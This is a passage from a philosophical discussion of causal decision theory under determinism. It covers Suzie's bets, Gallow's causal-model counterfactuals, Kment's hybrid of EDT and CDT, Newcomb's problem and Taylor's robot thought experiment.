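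A defender of CDT could adopt Dorr's account instead. On that account, if Suzie took Bet 1, the distant past would have been different and P would have been false, so CDT recommends Bet 2. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, confirms that this gives Ahmed's preferred answers. It also reports his objection that the resulting theory relies on a kind of counterfactual dependence that isn't causal.

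Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that rewording the bet brings the problem back. P is now the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, combined with the state the world was actually in yesterday, necessitate Bet 2. On Dorr's account, the laws would have been the same whatever Suzie did. The phrase "the state the world was actually in" also refers to the same state in every world she imagines. CDT therefore treats the truth of P as fixed and recommends Bet 1 again.

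Another response is that Suzie isn't making a real choice. James Joyce argues that if the past and the laws leave only one option open, there is nothing to decide, so an agent should evaluate its options on the assumption that determinism is false. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. You are very confident of determinism and can choose one of these two bets:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
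|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | win \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Bet against it | lose \$1,000,000 | win \$1 |

Joyce's reasoning seems to recommend betting against determinism to gain \$1, because it leaves out the column you think is almost certainly true.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow keeps the first three claims and rejects the fourth, the principle that if $P > Q$ and $P > R$, and $Q$ and $R$ together necessitate $S$, then $P > S$.

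Gallow rejects it because of his account of causal counterfactuals, on which a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. Such a model consists of some variables and the ways they influence each other, and we evaluate the counterfactual by setting the "if" variable directly, as in Pearl's method. A correct model can't contain variables that overlap, and one sign of overlap is that some combination of their values is impossible. Suppose a die landed on 5. Without this rule, we could conclude that if it hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd, or that if it hadn't landed odd, it would still have landed high. Neither seems true.

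Now take three variables: which option you choose, whether there is a miracle, and whether the initial conditions are the actual ones.

- A model with your choice and the miracle variable can be correct. Your choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so there would have been none if you had chosen differently.
- A model with your choice and the initial conditions can be correct too, and it implies that they would have been the same.
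- A model with all three can't be correct. The actual initial conditions and the absence of miracles necessitate $a$, so they are incompatible with your choosing anything else.

Each counterfactual is therefore true, but we can't combine them in any model. *Decision-making under determinism* similarly argues that the facts outside your causal control are not closed under logical consequence, because facts you can't control may together imply what you do.

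Gallow tests this with two bets adapted from Ahmed's. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet $a$ pays \$10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet $b$ pays \$1 if there is no miracle and \$11 if there is one. On Lewis's account, if you take $a$ you get \$10, but if you had taken $b$ there would have been a miracle and you would have got \$11. If you take $b$ you get \$1, but if you had taken $a$ you would have got nothing. CDT therefore recommends $b$, although you are certain that $b$ pays only \$1. A matching bet on the initial conditions raises the same problem for Dorr's account. With Gallow's counterfactuals, CDT recommends $a$ in both cases.

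Gallow's version of CDT gives no definite recommendation when a single bet depends on both the initial conditions and whether there are miracles. Suppose $a$ pays \$10 and $b$ pays \$1 if the initial conditions were as you believe and there are no miracles, and otherwise $a$ pays nothing and $b$ pays \$11. Evaluating this bet requires a model that includes your act, the initial conditions and whether there are miracles. Gallow says it is unclear which option is better, so he doesn't count the case against CDT. He adds that you can control a combination of things without controlling either of them. If you leave a coin untossed, you couldn't have chosen to make it land heads or chosen to make it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it. That is a fair point about control, but it doesn't help someone who is certain that $a$ pays \$10 and $b$ pays \$1 decide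 which to take.

Suzie's original bet also seems to remain a problem for CDT. P concerns only the distant past, because its definition specifies the actual laws. If Suzie's choice doesn't influence the past, CDT still holds P fixed and recommends Bet 1. Kment raises this problem for a proposal in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that keeps both the past and the laws by allowing impossible worlds. Keeping both causes trouble for Suzie because she wins \$10 only if the past that determines Bet 2 somehow leads to Bet 1.

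Gallow's approach wouldn't help Taylor's robot either. If "the robot's action" means what its program returns, the robot can't have code A and return Y. No correct model can then contain both the code and the action, because of the rule against overlapping variables. The approach therefore gives no verdict on "If the robot had done Y, its code would still have been A." Gallow relaxes the demand that an agent can combine its counterfactuals about an action into one complete description of what would happen.

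### Holding fixed what the decision doesn't affect

Kment starts from a different principle, that you should hold fixed any fact you are certain your decision doesn't affect. These facts include the past and the laws, unless there is backwards causation. Suzie is certain that the past and the laws together necessitate whatever she does, so she should stay certain of this when she imagines taking either bet. CDT violates the principle by giving weight to a case in which the past determines that she takes Bet 2, yet she takes Bet 1.

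If the unaffected facts rule out an option, there is no possible world where those facts hold and the agent takes it. Kment therefore evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. Under determinism, they allow Bet 1 only if they necessitate it, so on this assumption P is false and Bet 1 is worth −\$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth \$1, so Suzie should take it.

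The result is a mixture of EDT and CDT. For an option $A$, let $D$ be the claim that the unaffected facts settle whether you do $A$, and let $\Diamond A$ be the claim that they allow $A$. Then

$$U(A) = P(D \mid \Diamond A)\, V_E(A \mid D) + P(\neg D \mid \Diamond A)\, V_C(A \mid \neg D),$$

where $V_E$ is the value EDT gives the option and $V_C$ the value CDT gives it.

In Newcomb's problem, this means taking only the opaque box if you are certain that the past determines your choice, and taking both boxes if you are certain that it doesn't. The usual argument for taking both is that it pays \$1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Kment replies that Bet 1 also pays more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, yet Suzie should still refuse Bet 1.

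Critics object that the values of your options jump abruptly when you go from thinking the past makes your choice almost certain to thinking the past settles it. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past makes one of your choices 99.99% likely without settling it, taking only the opaque box is worth \$500,000 and taking both is worth \$501,000. If you become certain that the past settles your choice, the values change to \$990,000 and \$11,000. Kment replies that the jump is less surprising once we evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible, because the probability that the box is full given that assumption also jumps.

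In practice, the causal part of the theory may seldom affect the choice in this problem. If the past settles your choice, taking only the opaque box is better by \$979,000, and if it doesn't, taking both is better by \$1,000. A weight of just over 1/980 on the first case is therefore enough to favour taking only the opaque box. For someone equally inclined to either choice, that requires only about a 0.2% probability that the past settles it. Causal decision theorists who find taking both boxes obvious will regard this as a serious drawback. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that some such drawback is unavoidable. A decision theory that evaluates each option by supposing that it is taken can't recommend both betting on a well-supported deterministic theory and taking both boxes in a suitable Newcomb problem.

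Kment's account has odd results of its own. Suppose you must either assert a deterministic theory L or deny it, and you care only about saying something true. There are three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past settles that you deny it | 0.6 |
| L is true, and the past settles that you assert it | 0.1 |
| L is false, and nothing settles what you say | 0.3 |

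You are 70% confident of L. To evaluate asserting L, you set aside the first possibility, which doesn't allow you to assert it. That leaves 0.1 for L and 0.3 against, so an assertion has a ¼ chance of being true. To evaluate denying L, you set aside the second possibility. That leaves 0.6 for L and 0.3 against, so a denial has a ⅓ chance of being true. Because the denial is more likely to be true than the assertion, you should deny L, even though you think it is probably right. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, since most of your confidence in L comes from a case in which you don't assert it.

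For Taylor's robot, the code is presumably an unaffected fact, because someone wrote it before the robot decided. As long as the robot doesn't know what A returns, it can value Y by assuming that A returns Y, much as a nonrealist would. Once it has worked out that A returns X, it gives probability zero to the claim that the unaffected facts allow Y, and the value of Y is again 0/0. Kment accepts that such an option has no value, and doubts that even a perfectly rational adviser who knew all the unaffected facts would assign it one. His account therefore relaxes the demand that every option have a value when the agent knows too much about itself to be undecided.
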